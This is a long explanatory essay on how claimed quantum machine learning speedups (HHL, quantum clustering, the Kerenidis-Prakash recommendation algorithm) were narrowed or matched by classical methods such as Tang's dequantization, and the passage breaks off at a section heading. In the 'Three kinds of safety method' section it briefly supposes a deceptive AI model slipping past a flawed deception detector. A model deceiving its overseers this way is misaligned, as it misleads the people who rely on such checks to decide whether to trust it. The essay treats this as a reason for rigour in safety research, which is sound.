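# How claimed algorithmic breakthroughs shrink under scrutiny, and what AI safety researchers can learn from quantum machine learning

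## What a claim of an algorithmic breakthrough asserts

In July 2018 Ewin Tang, an 18-year-old who had just graduated from the University of Texas at Austin, posted an algorithm for ordinary computers that recommends products nearly as fast as a well-known quantum algorithm. Until then, the quantum algorithm had seemed exponentially faster than any algorithm for ordinary computers. The quantum computing researcher Scott Aaronson recalls in *Customers who liked this quantum recommendation engine might also like its dequantization* that he had asked Tang to prove that an algorithm like this one for ordinary computers could not exist.

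Researchers call a new algorithm a breakthrough when it does a task with far less of some resource, usually time, than existing algorithms. In quantum machine learning, which studies learning tasks on quantum computers, the usual claim is a speedup over ordinary, or "classical", computers. AI safety researchers make claims of a similar form about methods for understanding and controlling neural networks.

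Such a claim can be wrong even when every proof behind it is correct. The quantum recommendation algorithm worked as described, and in 2016 it was exponentially faster than every known classical algorithm. The mistake was to infer that it was exponentially faster than every possible classical algorithm.

### How running time grows

Computer scientists describe an algorithm's running time by how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, n. They count steps instead of seconds because seconds depend on the machine. Searching an unsorted list takes about n steps, so doubling the list doubles the work. If the list is sorted, an algorithm can check the middle item, discard the half that can't contain the target, and repeat. This takes about log n steps, the number of times n can be halved before reaching 1, so doubling the list adds only one step. The square root of n grows faster than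 log n but slower than n.

| Steps | n = one million | n = one trillion |
|---|---|---|
| n | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| square root of n | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| log n | about 20 | about 40 |

At a billion steps per second, the trillion-entry job takes about 17 minutes in the top row, a thousandth of a second in the middle row and 40 billionths of a second in the bottom row.

An exponential speedup turns a running time that grew as a power of n into one that grows only as a power of log n. It is called exponential because n equals 2 raised to the power log n. With a polynomial speedup, the old running time is at most a fixed power of the new one. Going from n to the square root of n is polynomial, for example, because the old time is the square of the new. Researchers prize exponential speedups partly because they survive a change of hardware, which can easily cancel out a polynomial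 speedup. *Defining and detecting quantum speedup* (Rønnow, Wang and colleagues, 2014) explains the standard assumption that any classical computer can simulate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown, so the details of the machine can't close an exponential gap.

An exponentially faster algorithm can still be slower on a given problem. An algorithm that takes (log₂ n)⁶ steps is exponentially faster than one that takes n steps, but when n is one million, it takes about 63 million steps and the other takes one million. It takes fewer steps only once n exceeds about 600 million.

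### Proved limits and missing rivals

Writing down a fast algorithm shows that a task can be done quickly, but showing that it can't requires ruling out every algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. A proof of this sort, called a lower bound, establishes that no method of a stated kind can use less than a stated amount of time or another resource.

Some lower bounds are easy to prove. Suppose a prize may or may not be in one of n closed boxes, and a classical method must determine with certainty whether it is there. The prize could be in any box left unopened, so in the worst case the method must open all n. This argument counts only the number of times a box is opened, and it applies only to methods that open boxes one at a time. A quantum computer can query many boxes in superposition, and Grover's algorithm, the standard quantum search method, finds the prize with about the square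 root of n queries. Lower bounds have been proven for both classical and quantum methods, so the speedup is known to be quadratic and no more.

Rønnow and colleagues define quantum speedup as the classical running time divided by the quantum running time, and they distinguish five kinds according to the classical comparison. A "provable" speedup comes with a proof that no classical algorithm can do better, as with Grover's algorithm, but most claims have no such proof. A "strong" speedup is measured against the best possible classical algorithm, known or not, which often makes the ratio impossible to compute. Plain "speedup" uses the best available classical algorithm, a "potential" speedup uses whichever one the researchers picked, and a "limited" speedup uses a classical version of the same approach. When they wrote in 2014, Shor's algorithm for factoring large numbers, probably the most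 famous quantum algorithm, had only a plain speedup. It was exponentially faster than every known classical method, but nobody had proved that a better one was impossible. They also note that agreement on the "best available" algorithm can depend on the year and on whom one asks.

Decades without a faster rival are some evidence that an algorithm is the best possible, but weaker evidence than one might hope. The fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, takes about n log n steps, and nobody improved on that figure from the 1960s until 2026. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how OpenAI then proved that roughly n times the square root of log n arithmetic operations of the relevant kind are enough, and that no method can use substantially fewer. Experts can also believe in a faster algorithm that doesn't exist. Multiplying two n-by-n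 tables of numbers takes about n³ steps by the schoolbook method, and Aaronson had often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that the true exponent was 2. On the same day as the Fourier result, OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4.

### Users, films and singular values

The recommendation problem starts from a grid with a row for each user and a column for each film. Here is a small example, with ratings from 1 to 5.

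| | Thriller A | Thriller B | Comedy A | Comedy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Chloe | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Dev | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

A vector is a list of numbers, such as Ana's ratings (5, 5, 1, 1). A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, such as the whole grid.

The sixteen numbers in this matrix can be produced by adding two patterns. In the first, every user gives every item a 3. In the second, each user adds 2 for their favoured genre and subtracts 2 for the rest, which gives the 5s and 1s. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent patterns needed to produce it, so this one has rank 2, and it would still have rank 2 with a million users of the same two types.

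Each pattern has a strength, its singular value. Formally, one writes the matrix A as a sum

A = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where each u is a list of weights for users, each v is a list of weights for films, all of these lists have length 1, and the u's are at right angles to one another, as are the v's. The numbers σ are the singular values. In the example, u₁ and v₁ are both (½, ½, ½, ½) and σ₁ is 12, which puts 12 × ½ × ½ = 3 in every cell. The genre pattern has weights (½, ½, −½, −½) and a singular value of 8, which gives plus or minus 2.

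Real tables are less tidy. If Dev rates Comedy B at 4 instead of 5, the rank rises to 3, and the non-zero singular values become about 11.8, 7.8 and 0.5. Dropping the weakest pattern barely changes the table, so people call such a matrix low-rank even when its exact rank is higher. *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (Tang, 2019) gives the usual reason for expecting real ratings to be low-rank in this sense: users tend to fall into a small number of classes.

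The condition number is a matrix's largest singular value divided by its smallest, and it matters when solving a system of linear equations. With one user and one film of each type, the matrix has rows (5, 1) and (1, 5), singular values 6 and 4, and a condition number of 1.5. The equations 5x + y = 6 and x + 5y = 6 have the solution x = y = 1. Changing the right-hand sides by 1 percent, to 6.06 and 5.94, changes the solution by 1.5 percent, to x = 1.015 and y = 0.985.

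Now suppose that the two users have almost the same taste, with rows (5, 4.9) and (4.9, 5). The singular values are 9.9 and 0.1, so the condition number is 99. When both right-hand sides are 9.9, the solution is again x = 1, y = 1. Changing them to 10 and 9.8, again by about 1 percent, changes the solution to x = 2, y = 0. If the smallest singular value is zero, there is no unique solution.

### Amplitudes and measurement

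A quantum state is also a list of numbers, called amplitudes, whose squared magnitudes add up to 1. Amplitudes can be negative or complex. A state of 20 qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, has about a million amplitudes, and a state of 40 qubits has about a trillion. Much of the hope for quantum machine learning comes from the possibility of holding so many numbers in so few qubits.

The list is hard to read back because a measurement reveals only one index, with probability equal to that index's amplitude squared, and the rest of the state is lost. In Ana's row, the squares of 5, 5, 1 and 1 add up to 52, so dividing each rating by the square root of 52 gives amplitudes of about 0.69, 0.69, 0.14 and 0.14. Measuring the state yields each thriller with probability 25/52, or about 48 percent, and each comedy with probability 1/52, or about 2 percent.

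The algorithm returns one film that is a decent recommendation, but not the user's full row of ratings. Aaronson points out in *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms* that learning any specific entry of a quantum state with n entries generally takes about n runs of the algorithm, which eliminates any exponential speedup.

### The five parts of a claim

A full statement of a claimed algorithmic breakthrough specifies the task, the resource saved, anything the method assumes is already available, the baseline (the rival method used for comparison) and the range of cases in which the gain holds. The phrase "exponential speedup for recommendations" leaves out most of what the computer scientists Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash claimed for their quantum algorithm in 2016.

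The recommendation algorithm draws one product at random from a user's row in a low-rank approximation of the grid, favouring the high entries, rather than filling in the grid's blanks. Quanta Magazine's *Major Quantum Computing Advance Made Obsolete by Teenager* credits part of the speedup to this simplification. A fair comparison should allow a classical algorithm to simplify the task in the same way. Aaronson's essay makes this point about quantum algorithms for linear equations, which work only on special systems and return only partial information about the solution. The essay argues that classical algorithms should be judged on the same restricted problem, which makes a clever classical method much harder to rule out.

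The resource in this case was time, but it could also be memory, accuracy or the number of samples, and a saving in one need not carry over to another. *A Primer on Quantum Machine Learning* (Chang and Cerezo, 2025) gives an example. The number of samples needed to fully describe an unknown state of n qubits grows exponentially with n, while the number needed to predict most measurements on it grows only linearly. But computing those predictions from the samples still takes exponential time in general.

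A claim also rests on an input assumption, which is whatever the method is given without counting the work of producing it. Kerenidis and Prakash assumed that the ratings were already stored in a data structure from which a quantum computer could quickly load a row as amplitudes. This loading is called state preparation, and it is slow without such help. Tang cites a lower bound of about the square root of n steps for an arbitrary list of n entries. Loading a trillion entries would therefore take at least about a million steps, before running an algorithm whose main attraction is that its number of steps is some small power of 40. Chang and Cerezo call this whole family of algorithms "a cautionary tale about data access".

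Kerenidis and Prakash compared their algorithm with the best classical methods known, whose running time grew in proportion to the numbers of users and products. That was a fair baseline. Baselines can mislead in less obvious ways, and so can bad settings for the new method. Rønnow and colleagues compared two programs that search for good solutions by making random changes and gradually reducing the randomness, one of them modelled on quantum physics. When they gave the quantum-style program the same long run time at every problem size, it ran longer than it needed to on small problems. Its total computing time therefore rose only slowly at first, and it seemed to improve relative to the other program as the problems grew. When they tuned the run time for each size, its relative performance got worse as the problems grew.

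Retellings of a claim most readily leave out the range of cases it covers. The recommendation algorithm needed a preference matrix of low rank, and it needed to know a constant fraction of all the ratings, which Tang calls impractical. Proved limits also cover only some cases. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) used an AI system to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which implies that for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a classical computer needs at most polynomially more reads of the data than a quantum one. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) states the restriction to random inputs and adds that Shor's algorithm relies on a rare pattern in its input. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, nevertheless told his 137,000 followers on X that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". Aaronson (2026),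 in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, replied that the theorem does not apply to factoring or the simulation of physics. The theorem also covers only yes-or-no questions. For search problems, Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry showed in 2022 that exponential speedups are possible even on random inputs.

### Three kinds of safety method

Claims about AI safety methods divide into the same five parts, but a false one does more harm than wasting research time, because people use these methods to decide whether to trust a model. Interpretability methods examine a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, to find out what it represents. If a supposed deception detector actually tracks the topic of conversation, its users may trust a deceptive model. Verification methods produce certificates, which are proofs that a network's output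 has a stated property for every input in a stated set. Anyone who overestimates that set will rely on the network for inputs the proof doesn't cover. Training methods adjust a network's parameters to change its behavior, for instance to make it refuse dangerous requests. A developer who mistakes the effect of extra tuning for the effect of a new method may release a model that is no safer than the last one.

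## 2008 to 2017: quantum algorithms that promised exponential speedups

The quantum recommendation algorithm that Tang matched in 2018 came at the end of a decade of work that began with linear equations. Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd's *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations* (2008) described an algorithm that handles n equations in n unknowns in time that grows with log n. A classical computer needs n steps just to write down the n unknowns. Researchers call the algorithm HHL after its inventors, and many quantum learning algorithms of the next ten years extended it or used it as a component.

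### How HHL works

The problem is to find the vector x for which Ax = b, given the matrix A and the vector b. HHL relies on A's eigenvectors, which are the vectors that A stretches or shrinks without turning. The stretching factor is the eigenvalue. If A is symmetric, any b is a sum of eigenvectors, and one can solve the equations by dividing each piece of b by its eigenvalue. (If A isn't symmetric, HHL places it inside a larger matrix that is.)

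The matrix from before, with rows (5, 1) and (1, 5), has eigenvectors (1, 1), with eigenvalue 6, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 4. If b is (14, −2), it equals 6 times (1, 1) plus 8 times (1, −1). Dividing each piece by its eigenvalue gives 1 times (1, 1) plus 2 times (1, −1), so x = (3, −1). HHL does the same thing in five steps.

1. **Load b.** The computer prepares a state whose amplitudes are proportional to the entries of b. This takes only log n qubits.
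2. **Apply the matrix as a time evolution.** The computer puts the state through a process, written e^(iAt), that turns the phase of each eigenvector piece like the hand of a clock. The speed of each hand is proportional to the eigenvalue, so here one hand turns one and a half times as fast as the other. The computer does this for many durations t in superposition.
3. **Extract the eigenvalues.** A standard routine called phase estimation works out the speed of each hand and records the eigenvalue beside its piece. Nobody has to know the eigenvectors in advance.
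4. **Divide.** The computer adds a flag qubit and rotates it so that its amplitude for 1 is proportional to one over the eigenvalue. It then runs the third step backwards to erase the eigenvalues, and measures the flag. If the result is 1, the remaining state is the solution, and if it is 0, the attempt has failed. In the example, the (1, −1) piece can keep all of its amplitude and the (1, 1) piece keeps two thirds, which gives an 80 percent chance of success.
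5. **Measure.** The final amplitudes are in the ratio 3 to −1, so a direct measurement yields the first index 90 percent of the time and the second 10 percent of the time. It doesn't reveal that the second entry is negative. Other measurements estimate some overall property of x, such as how much of its weight lies in a chosen group of entries.

Harrow and colleagues put the running time at about log(n)·s²·κ²/ε, where κ is the condition number, s is the sparsity (the largest number of non-zero entries in any row) and ε is the permitted error. The condition number is squared because it affects both the evolution time and the number of attempts. Phase estimation needs longer evolutions to measure eigenvalues more precisely, and small eigenvalues need the most precision because the algorithm divides by them, so the evolution time is about κ/ε. The probability that the flag comes up 1 can be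 as low as about 1/κ², which would require about κ² attempts, but a quantum technique called amplitude amplification reduces this to about κ.

Aaronson gives a running time of roughly log(n)·κ·s/ε, without the squares. Childs, Kothari and Somma (2015), in *Quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations with exponentially improved dependence*, reduced the factor 1/ε to a power of log(1/ε). Their improvement applies to preparing the solution state. Estimating a number from that state still requires repeated measurements, so the total running time for that task still grows as a power of 1/ε.

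Harrow and colleagues used the conjugate gradient method as their classical baseline, which takes about n·s·√κ·log(1/ε) steps on a favourable class of matrices. HHL's step count grows much more slowly with n, but faster with κ and 1/ε. Suppose s is 10, κ is 100 and ε is 0.01. Ignoring constant factors, HHL takes 2 billion steps for a million equations, and the conjugate gradient method takes about 700 million. For a trillion equations, HHL takes 4 billion steps and the conjugate gradient method about 700 trillion.

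### Any quantum computation as a linear system

Harrow and colleagues showed how to turn any quantum computation into a linear system, which was strong evidence that no classical method could close this gap for every linear system.

Take a quantum program with T steps, and let U be an operation that performs the next step and moves a clock forward. Now define A = I − e^(−1/T)·U, where I is the matrix that changes nothing. The inverse of A is the sum

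I + e^(−1/T)·U + e^(−2/T)·U² + …

so the solution of the linear system contains the program's state after no steps, one step, two steps and so on. Harrow and colleagues arranged the clock so that the program sits finished for T ticks. Measuring the clock then catches the finished result at least a tenth of the time. The matrix is sparse and its condition number grows only in proportion to T. A classical algorithm whose running time was a power of log n, κ and 1/ε could therefore simulate every quantum computer efficiently, and could factor large numbers with Shor's algorithm. Few computer scientists believe that this is possible.

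The proof covers the hardest linear systems, which needn't resemble any that come from data. Aaronson calls the systems it produces "extremely artificial" and argues that the credit for such a speedup belongs to the algorithm HHL is simulating, such as Shor's. When a reader of his blog asked how large a linear system would be needed to break today's encryption this way, Aaronson guessed something like 10^10,000 equations.

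### Four conditions

In his 2015 essay, Aaronson listed four conditions, all of which an application must meet for HHL to be exponentially faster.

The computer must load b quickly. The usual proposal is a quantum random access memory (QRAM), which a quantum computer could read at many addresses in superposition. Even then, the entries of b must be fairly even in size. The straightforward method starts with equal amplitudes on all n addresses, looks up all the entries together and scales each amplitude by its entry. If one entry is 1 and the others are 0, nearly all the amplitude is lost, and the computer must search for the nonzero entry, which takes about √n queries. If the loading time grows as a fixed power of n, loading alone removes the exponential speedup. To avoid the problem of uneven entries, the memory can also hold partial sums of the squared entries, or b can follow a formula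 simple enough for the computer to generate it without a memory.

The computer must also be able to apply A quickly as a time evolution. It can do so if A is sparse and a QRAM holds the position and value of every non-zero entry, or if A is one of a few other special types of matrix. In a matrix with no zeros, s equals n, so the factor of s in the running time alone eliminates the exponential speedup.

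The third requirement is a small condition number, κ. If κ grows like √n, the κ² factor in the original running time grows like n, and the exponential speedup is lost. It isn't obvious which matrices meet this requirement. In the comments under his post, Aaronson guessed that a random sparse matrix would usually be well-conditioned, and a commenter replied that its condition number probably grows as a power of n. Harrow and colleagues suggested inverting only the well-conditioned part of such a matrix and flagging the rest, but that gives only part of the solution.

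Finally, the user must be satisfied with a summary of x, since reading out individual entries takes too many runs. Some summaries are useful. For instance, if every entry of x is 1 or −1, the output state is enough to estimate the fraction that are −1, as *New Developments in Quantum Algorithms* (2010) points out.

Aaronson knew of only one attempt to check an application against all four conditions. Clader, Jacobs and Sprouse used HHL to calculate how strongly an object scatters electromagnetic waves. They could compute A and b from a regular object's shape, so they didn't need a QRAM. Their matrix was sparse, its condition number seemed to stay bounded in numerical tests, and they needed only a few properties of the solution. But they could report only that they had found no equally fast classical algorithm for this restricted problem.

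### A memory that reads many addresses at once

*Quantum random access memory* (Giovannetti, Lloyd and Maccone, 2007) proposed the best-known QRAM design. The memory cells sit at the ends of a branching tree, and each bit of the address determines whether to go left or right at one level. In a conventional memory of this shape, each address bit sets every switch on its level, so reading one of a million cells involves about a million switches. A quantum version of that conventional scheme would entangle the address with all of them, and an error in a single switch could badly damage the result.

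In their "bucket brigade" design, each junction starts in a waiting state. The first address bit sets the junction at the top. The second bit passes through it and sets one of the two junctions below, and so on down the tree. Only the junctions along the route leave the waiting state, so a memory of a million cells uses about 20 of them per lookup.

HHL's exponential speedup depends on whether the waiting junctions really need no active control. In a footnote, Aaronson points out that a QRAM with a separate processor for every stored number would make the quantum computer unnecessary, because those processors could divide up the work and solve the linear system classically in about (log n)² steps. With such a QRAM, HHL looks exponentially faster only because the comparison gives the quantum computer n processors and the classical computer one.

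Jaques and Rattew (2023), in *QRAM*, extended the argument to any memory that needs outside control for each query, and proved that most of the large-scale quantum advantage in linear algebra disappears with such a memory. The outside control needn't be a full processor. According to *From Bits to Qubits* (2026), if each routing operation requires a constant amount of energy, control or error correction, the resources needed for a query grow in proportion to the size of the memory. *On the robustness of bucket brigade quantum RAM* (2015) points out that error correction is a particular problem for the bucket brigade because it means acting on every component, but adds that algorithms with few queries, including those for machine learning, might manage without it. *Experimental realization of the bucket-brigade quantum random access memory* (2025) reports a laboratory demonstration, but Jaques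 and Rattew consider a large passive memory that uses few resources per query unlikely with existing proposals.

### A clustering algorithm and its classical rival

Lloyd, Mohseni and Rebentrost (2013), in *Quantum algorithms for supervised and unsupervised machine learning*, applied similar ideas to sorting data into clusters. In one task, the algorithm takes two groups of m vectors, each with n entries, and assigns a new vector u to the group whose average is closer. It does this by estimating inner products, which measure how well two vectors line up, in about log(mn)/ε steps. The best classical methods they knew of took time that grew as a power of mn.

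Aaronson asked where the quantum states would come from. If the computer prepares them from lists in a QRAM, the straightforward method requires entries of similar size. But with such entries, a classical computer can estimate the same inner products by random sampling. It picks a position at random, multiplies the two entries there, multiplies the result by n, and averages over many picks. No position matters much more than the others, so about 1/ε² picks are enough however long the vectors are. The whole classical computation takes about log(mn)/ε² steps.

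For an error of 0.01, the quantum algorithm is therefore about 100 times faster, whether the vectors have a thousand entries or a trillion. This quadratic speedup is useful but far from exponential. The classical algorithm was easy to find once Aaronson had stated the condition under which the quantum algorithm worked.

An exponential speedup is still possible in a modified version of the task, where the computer compares u with the Fourier transform of v. Each entry of the transform depends on all of v, so a few samples of v reveal little about it. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proved that a classical algorithm needs at least about √n/log n steps for this, while a quantum computer needs about log n. Their proof requires that u and v each be random when considered alone, and the quantum computer still has to load both vectors quickly. Aaronson's general rule is that the quantum computer must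 have a fast way to create a superposition whose matching probability distribution no classical computer can create quickly.

Another way to avoid the loading problem is to start with a small input. In 2014 Lloyd, Garnerone and Zanardi proposed an algorithm that counts holes of various dimensions in a cloud of n points. Its only input is the n(n−1)/2 distances between points, from which it builds a superposition over as many as 2ⁿ shapes. Aaronson expects that the data will often contain only a small fraction of the possible shapes, in which case the algorithm can still take exponential time.

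### Principal components and support vectors

Principal component analysis finds the few strongest patterns in a dataset, such as a taste for thrillers or comedies in a table of film ratings. Lloyd, Mohseni and Rebentrost (2013), in *Quantum principal component analysis*, do this by encoding the data's matrix of correlations in a quantum state and preparing many copies of it. Partially swapping one copy with a second state changes the second state slightly, as if the matrix had acted on it for a short time. Repeating this with fresh copies gives the time evolution that phase estimation needs, even though the matrix isn't sparse.

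For a matrix with d rows and R important patterns, the method takes time proportional to R·log d. It requires about 1/ε³ copies of the state, and for ordinary data those copies come from a QRAM. It also depends on a few large eigenvalues dominating the rest, so in effect it requires the matrix to be low-rank instead of sparse. If all d eigenvalues are about equal, the evolution must run for time proportional to d, and the exponential speedup disappears.

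Rebentrost, Mohseni and Lloyd (2013) made the same trade in *Quantum support vector machine for big data classification*. A support vector machine separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. With m training examples of n entries each, the classical method takes about m²(n + m) steps. Rebentrost and colleagues rewrote the training problem as a system of linear equations to use HHL, but the smallest eigenvalue of their matrix can be about 1/m. The condition number then grows in proportion to m, which violates Aaronson's third condition, so they ignored all eigenvalues below a cutoff. This is reasonable when a few patterns describe the data well.

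Their algorithm's running time is about log(mn)·κ³/ε³, where κ is now the condition number after the cutoff. With κ at 10 and ε at 0.1, the cubed terms multiply the logarithm by a million. They also cited an argument that a classical computer needs at least about m steps to find a low-rank approximation "in the absence of prior knowledge", but their quantum algorithm started with its data already loaded.

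Some researchers in the field did not consider exponential speedups for learning established. *Quantum Algorithms for Nearest-Neighbor Methods for Supervised and Unsupervised Learning* (2014), which presents quantum algorithms for classification and clustering, calls the existence of such speedups an open question.

### One recommendation at a time

Kerenidis and Prakash (2016), in *Quantum Recommendation Systems*, chose a task for which the usual restrictions seemed natural. They imagined a platform with about 100 million users and a million products. A table of users and products has a 1 wherever a product would be a good recommendation for a user and a 0 elsewhere, but the platform knows only some of the entries. They assumed the full table's approximate rank, k, was at most 100.

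A typical classical system of the time computed the k strongest patterns in advance, in a number of steps that was a power of mn for m users and n products. It then used about n·k steps for each visiting user, or 100 million on this platform. The quantum algorithm skips the advance computation, and its number of steps is a power of k times a power of log(mn).

The paper describes a way to store the data in trees, one for each user. The leaves hold the squares of the user's entries, along with their signs, and every junction holds the sum of the leaves below it. The design also works for ordinary ratings. In Ana's tree, the leaves hold 25, 25, 1 and 1. The junction above the thrillers holds 50, the one above the comedies holds 2, and the top holds 52.

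To load Ana's row, the computer rotates one qubit to give it a 50/52 chance of indicating "thriller". It then rotates a second qubit to split each genre's probability between its two films, using the numbers one level down. A million products would take 20 rotations. Updating the tree also takes few steps. If Ana raises one comedy from 1 to 3, the system changes that leaf to 9, the comedy junction to 10 and the top to 60. The sums in the tree are the partial sums that Aaronson had said an uneven vector would need.

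After loading a user's row, the algorithm uses phase estimation to find the singular value for each pattern in the row. It keeps the patterns whose singular values exceed a threshold and discards the others, using a flag qubit much as HHL does. Measuring the remaining state gives the recommended product.

Kerenidis and Prakash compared their algorithm with HHL point by point. The tree handles data loading, and the matrix doesn't have to be sparse. The running time doesn't depend on the condition number, because the algorithm only has to distinguish large singular values from small ones and never divides by them. A user needs only one good recommendation, so the algorithm doesn't have to read out the whole row.

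They also bounded the quality of the recommendations. If the approximation differs from the true table by a fraction ε of the table's overall size, a sampled product is bad with probability at most (ε/(1−ε))², which is about 1.2 percent when ε is 0.1. This probability is an average over users that gives more weight to those who like many products. To get a bound for most users individually, they had to assume that most users like a similar number of products.

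The computer still needs quantum access to the trees, so the doubts about QRAM apply here too. The platform also has to know a constant fraction of the table, and even 1 percent would require data on 10,000 products for the average user.

Still, Tang credits Kerenidis and Prakash with addressing all of Aaronson's caveats, which made a direct comparison with classical algorithms possible. In January 2018, *Quantum Computing in the NISQ era and beyond*, a survey of what early quantum computers might do, described the result as a significant speedup for a real-world application, but said nobody had a convincing argument that classical computers couldn't do the task.

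### What the retellings left out

Aaronson wrote that the original papers typically convey the limits of these algorithms and that secondhand accounts often lose them. He was right about the HHL paper, whose abstract restricts the method to sparse matrices, includes the condition number in the running time, and states that the user learns a property of the solution x instead of x itself. The abstract of the support vector machine paper also limits the exponential speedup to cases where classical sampling is slow.

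The clustering paper fits his description less well. Lloyd and colleagues promise "an exponential speed-up over classical algorithms" in the abstract. The QRAM appears only in the body, as does the claim, based on an earlier theorem of Aaronson's, that the classical problem is hard for vectors that have first gone through an operation such as a Fourier transform. In the discussion, they estimate that the world generates about 10¹⁸ bits of data a year, and write that a quantum state of 60 bits could represent all of it and a few hundred operations could cluster it. Someone would first have to load the data into the memory, which would take about 32 years at a billion bits per second.

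Later papers dropped more of the conditions. *Experimental realization of quantum algorithm for solving linear systems of equations* (2013) introduces HHL as a way to find the vector x, without mentioning the readout problem. *Entanglement-Based Machine Learning on a Quantum Computer* (Cai and Wu, 2014) tests the clustering method on vectors with at most eight entries and repeats the claim of an exponential speedup without the loading condition. The conclusion of *An All-Pair Quantum SVM Approach for Big Data Multiclass Classification* (2017) contrasts a logarithmic quantum running time with a polynomial classical one, but mentions neither low rank nor data loading. The survey *Quantum algorithms* (2015) is more careful. It puts "solving" in quotation marks and stresses that HHL and its relatives start with a quantum state and produce another one.

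Some papers also still describe the result as it stood before Tang's algorithm. *Parameterized 4-Qubit EWL Quantum Game Circuits with Dirac-Solow-Swan Hamiltonian Integration* (2026), published eight years after that algorithm, credits Kerenidis and Prakash's method with "significantly outperforming classical methods on large datasets".

Kerenidis and Prakash were careful in their abstract to compare their algorithm only with known classical methods that reconstruct the table. They also observed that recommending a product is easier than reconstructing the whole table, but then wrote, without a proof, that classical algorithms need the same resources for both.

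## 2018: a classical algorithm matches the quantum recommendation system

Tang set out to prove that Kerenidis and Prakash's speedup was real. In spring 2017 she took Aaronson's quantum information course at the University of Texas. He offered to supervise a project and gave her several problems to choose from. She told Quanta Magazine that the recommendation problem looked hard but was the easiest on his list.

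Aaronson wanted Tang to prove a lower bound showing that any classical algorithm, even a randomized one, must look up a number of ratings that grows as a power of the numbers of users and products. He thought this was obviously true, because the quantum algorithm used phase estimation, as Shor's factoring algorithm does, and without phase estimation a computer seemed to have to do linear algebra on the whole table. Tang gives a simpler reason for expecting a lower bound, which is that it was hard to believe anyone could carry out the algorithm's steps without reading the full input. *Quantum Computing in the NISQ era and beyond*, which appeared while she was working on the problem, notes that such a proof would strengthen confidence in quantum machine learning.

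### A year of looking for a lower bound

Tang started in the autumn of 2017 and made no progress. As she recalls in Quanta Magazine's *What Is the True Promise of Quantum Computing?* (2025), her main trouble was that she had no ideas to try. She began reading about related classical problems instead. One paper described a method far faster than the usual classical ones, but she put it aside because it relied on strange assumptions.

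Much later she tried to find the difficulty by splitting the quantum algorithm into two parts. The first finds a low-rank approximation to the table of ratings, and the second draws a product from one row of that approximation. She then realized that the paper she had put aside already showed how to do the first part, or something close to it, on a classical computer. That left a small, self-contained problem. She was glad to have something so concrete to prove hard, but after more thought she found a fast algorithm for it.

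She had trouble believing this, because Aaronson "was the authority" and seemed to think that no fast classical algorithm existed. But she kept having ideas for building an algorithm and had none for ruling one out. With her thesis deadline approaching, she wrote to Aaronson, who was sceptical at first. She spent the spring writing up the proof. A group of experts, including Kerenidis and Prakash, questioned her about it at Berkeley before she posted it in July 2018.

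Tang writes in *An overview of quantum-inspired classical sampling* that researchers had known the hard part of her algorithm, a fast way to find low-rank approximations, 15 to 20 years earlier. They apparently hadn't noticed the small remaining step, which she considers much easier to understand: using the output to sample a recommendation quickly. She was anxious during the research because she assumed somebody must have already thought of it. Others had proposed making recommendations by sampling, but their attempts stalled because they wrote out vectors as long as the list of products. Kerenidis himself was an author of the 2002 paper whose model of recommendation is closest to Tang's.

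So the lack of a known fast classical algorithm in 2016 was weaker evidence than it seemed. Researchers had worked on recommendation for many years, but few had been looking for an algorithm that returns a single product in so few steps.

### Sample and query access

With ordinary storage, a program can look up any entry of a vector. Tang calls this query access. Her algorithm needs more, which she calls sample and query access. For a vector x, a program must be able to do three things quickly:

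- read any entry xᵢ;
- learn the length ‖x‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries;
- draw an index at random, so that index i comes up with probability xᵢ²/‖x‖².

The third ability makes some hard tasks easy. Suppose a vector has a million entries, all 1 except for a single 1,000 in an unknown place. A program that can only look up entries needs about half a million lookups on average to find it. But the square of 1,000 is a million, about the same as the sum of all the other squares, so a random draw weighted by the squares lands on the large entry about half the time.

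The trees that Kerenidis and Prakash designed for loading quantum states provide all three abilities. For example, the leaves of the tree for x = (1, 2, 2, 4) hold the squares 1, 4, 4 and 16, along with the sign of each entry. The junction above the first two leaves holds their sum, 5, and the one above the last two holds 20. The root holds the total, 25, so the length of x is √25 = 5.

To draw an index, a program starts at the root and moves down at random, choosing each branch with probability proportional to the number it holds. It goes left with probability 5/25 and right with probability 20/25. If it goes right, it picks the third entry with probability 4/20 and the fourth with probability 16/20. The fourth entry comes up with probability 20/25 × 16/20 = 16/25, which is its share of the total. The number of steps equals the depth of the tree, which is 2 here and 20 for a million entries.

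The classical computer makes a random choice at each level of the tree, where the quantum computer would rotate a qubit. The resulting sample has exactly the same distribution as a measurement of the quantum state for x.

For a matrix, the program needs sample and query access to each row and to the list of row lengths. Another tree, whose leaves are the roots of the row trees, provides access to this list and lets the program draw a user with probability proportional to the squared length of that user's row. The running times of the quantum and classical algorithms don't include building the trees, which takes at least one step per known rating. A platform can spread this work over time by updating the trees as ratings arrive.

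Some vectors allow sample access without a tree. For a vector of zeros and ones, a list of the positions of the ones is enough, because a program can pick from the list at random. If all entries have similar sizes, a program can pick a position uniformly at random and discard some picks to correct for the differences.

Tang (2018), in *Quantum-inspired classical algorithms for principal component analysis and supervised clustering*, uses this correspondence to define dequantization. To dequantize a quantum algorithm that maps input states to an output state, one must find a classical algorithm that, given sample and query access to the input vectors, provides sample and query access to the output vector. The classical algorithm must give similar guarantees and be at most polynomially slower. If the quantum algorithm outputs a number instead, the classical one must output that number. Because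 output vectors come in the same form as the inputs, one dequantized routine can use another's output as its input.

### Estimating an inner product

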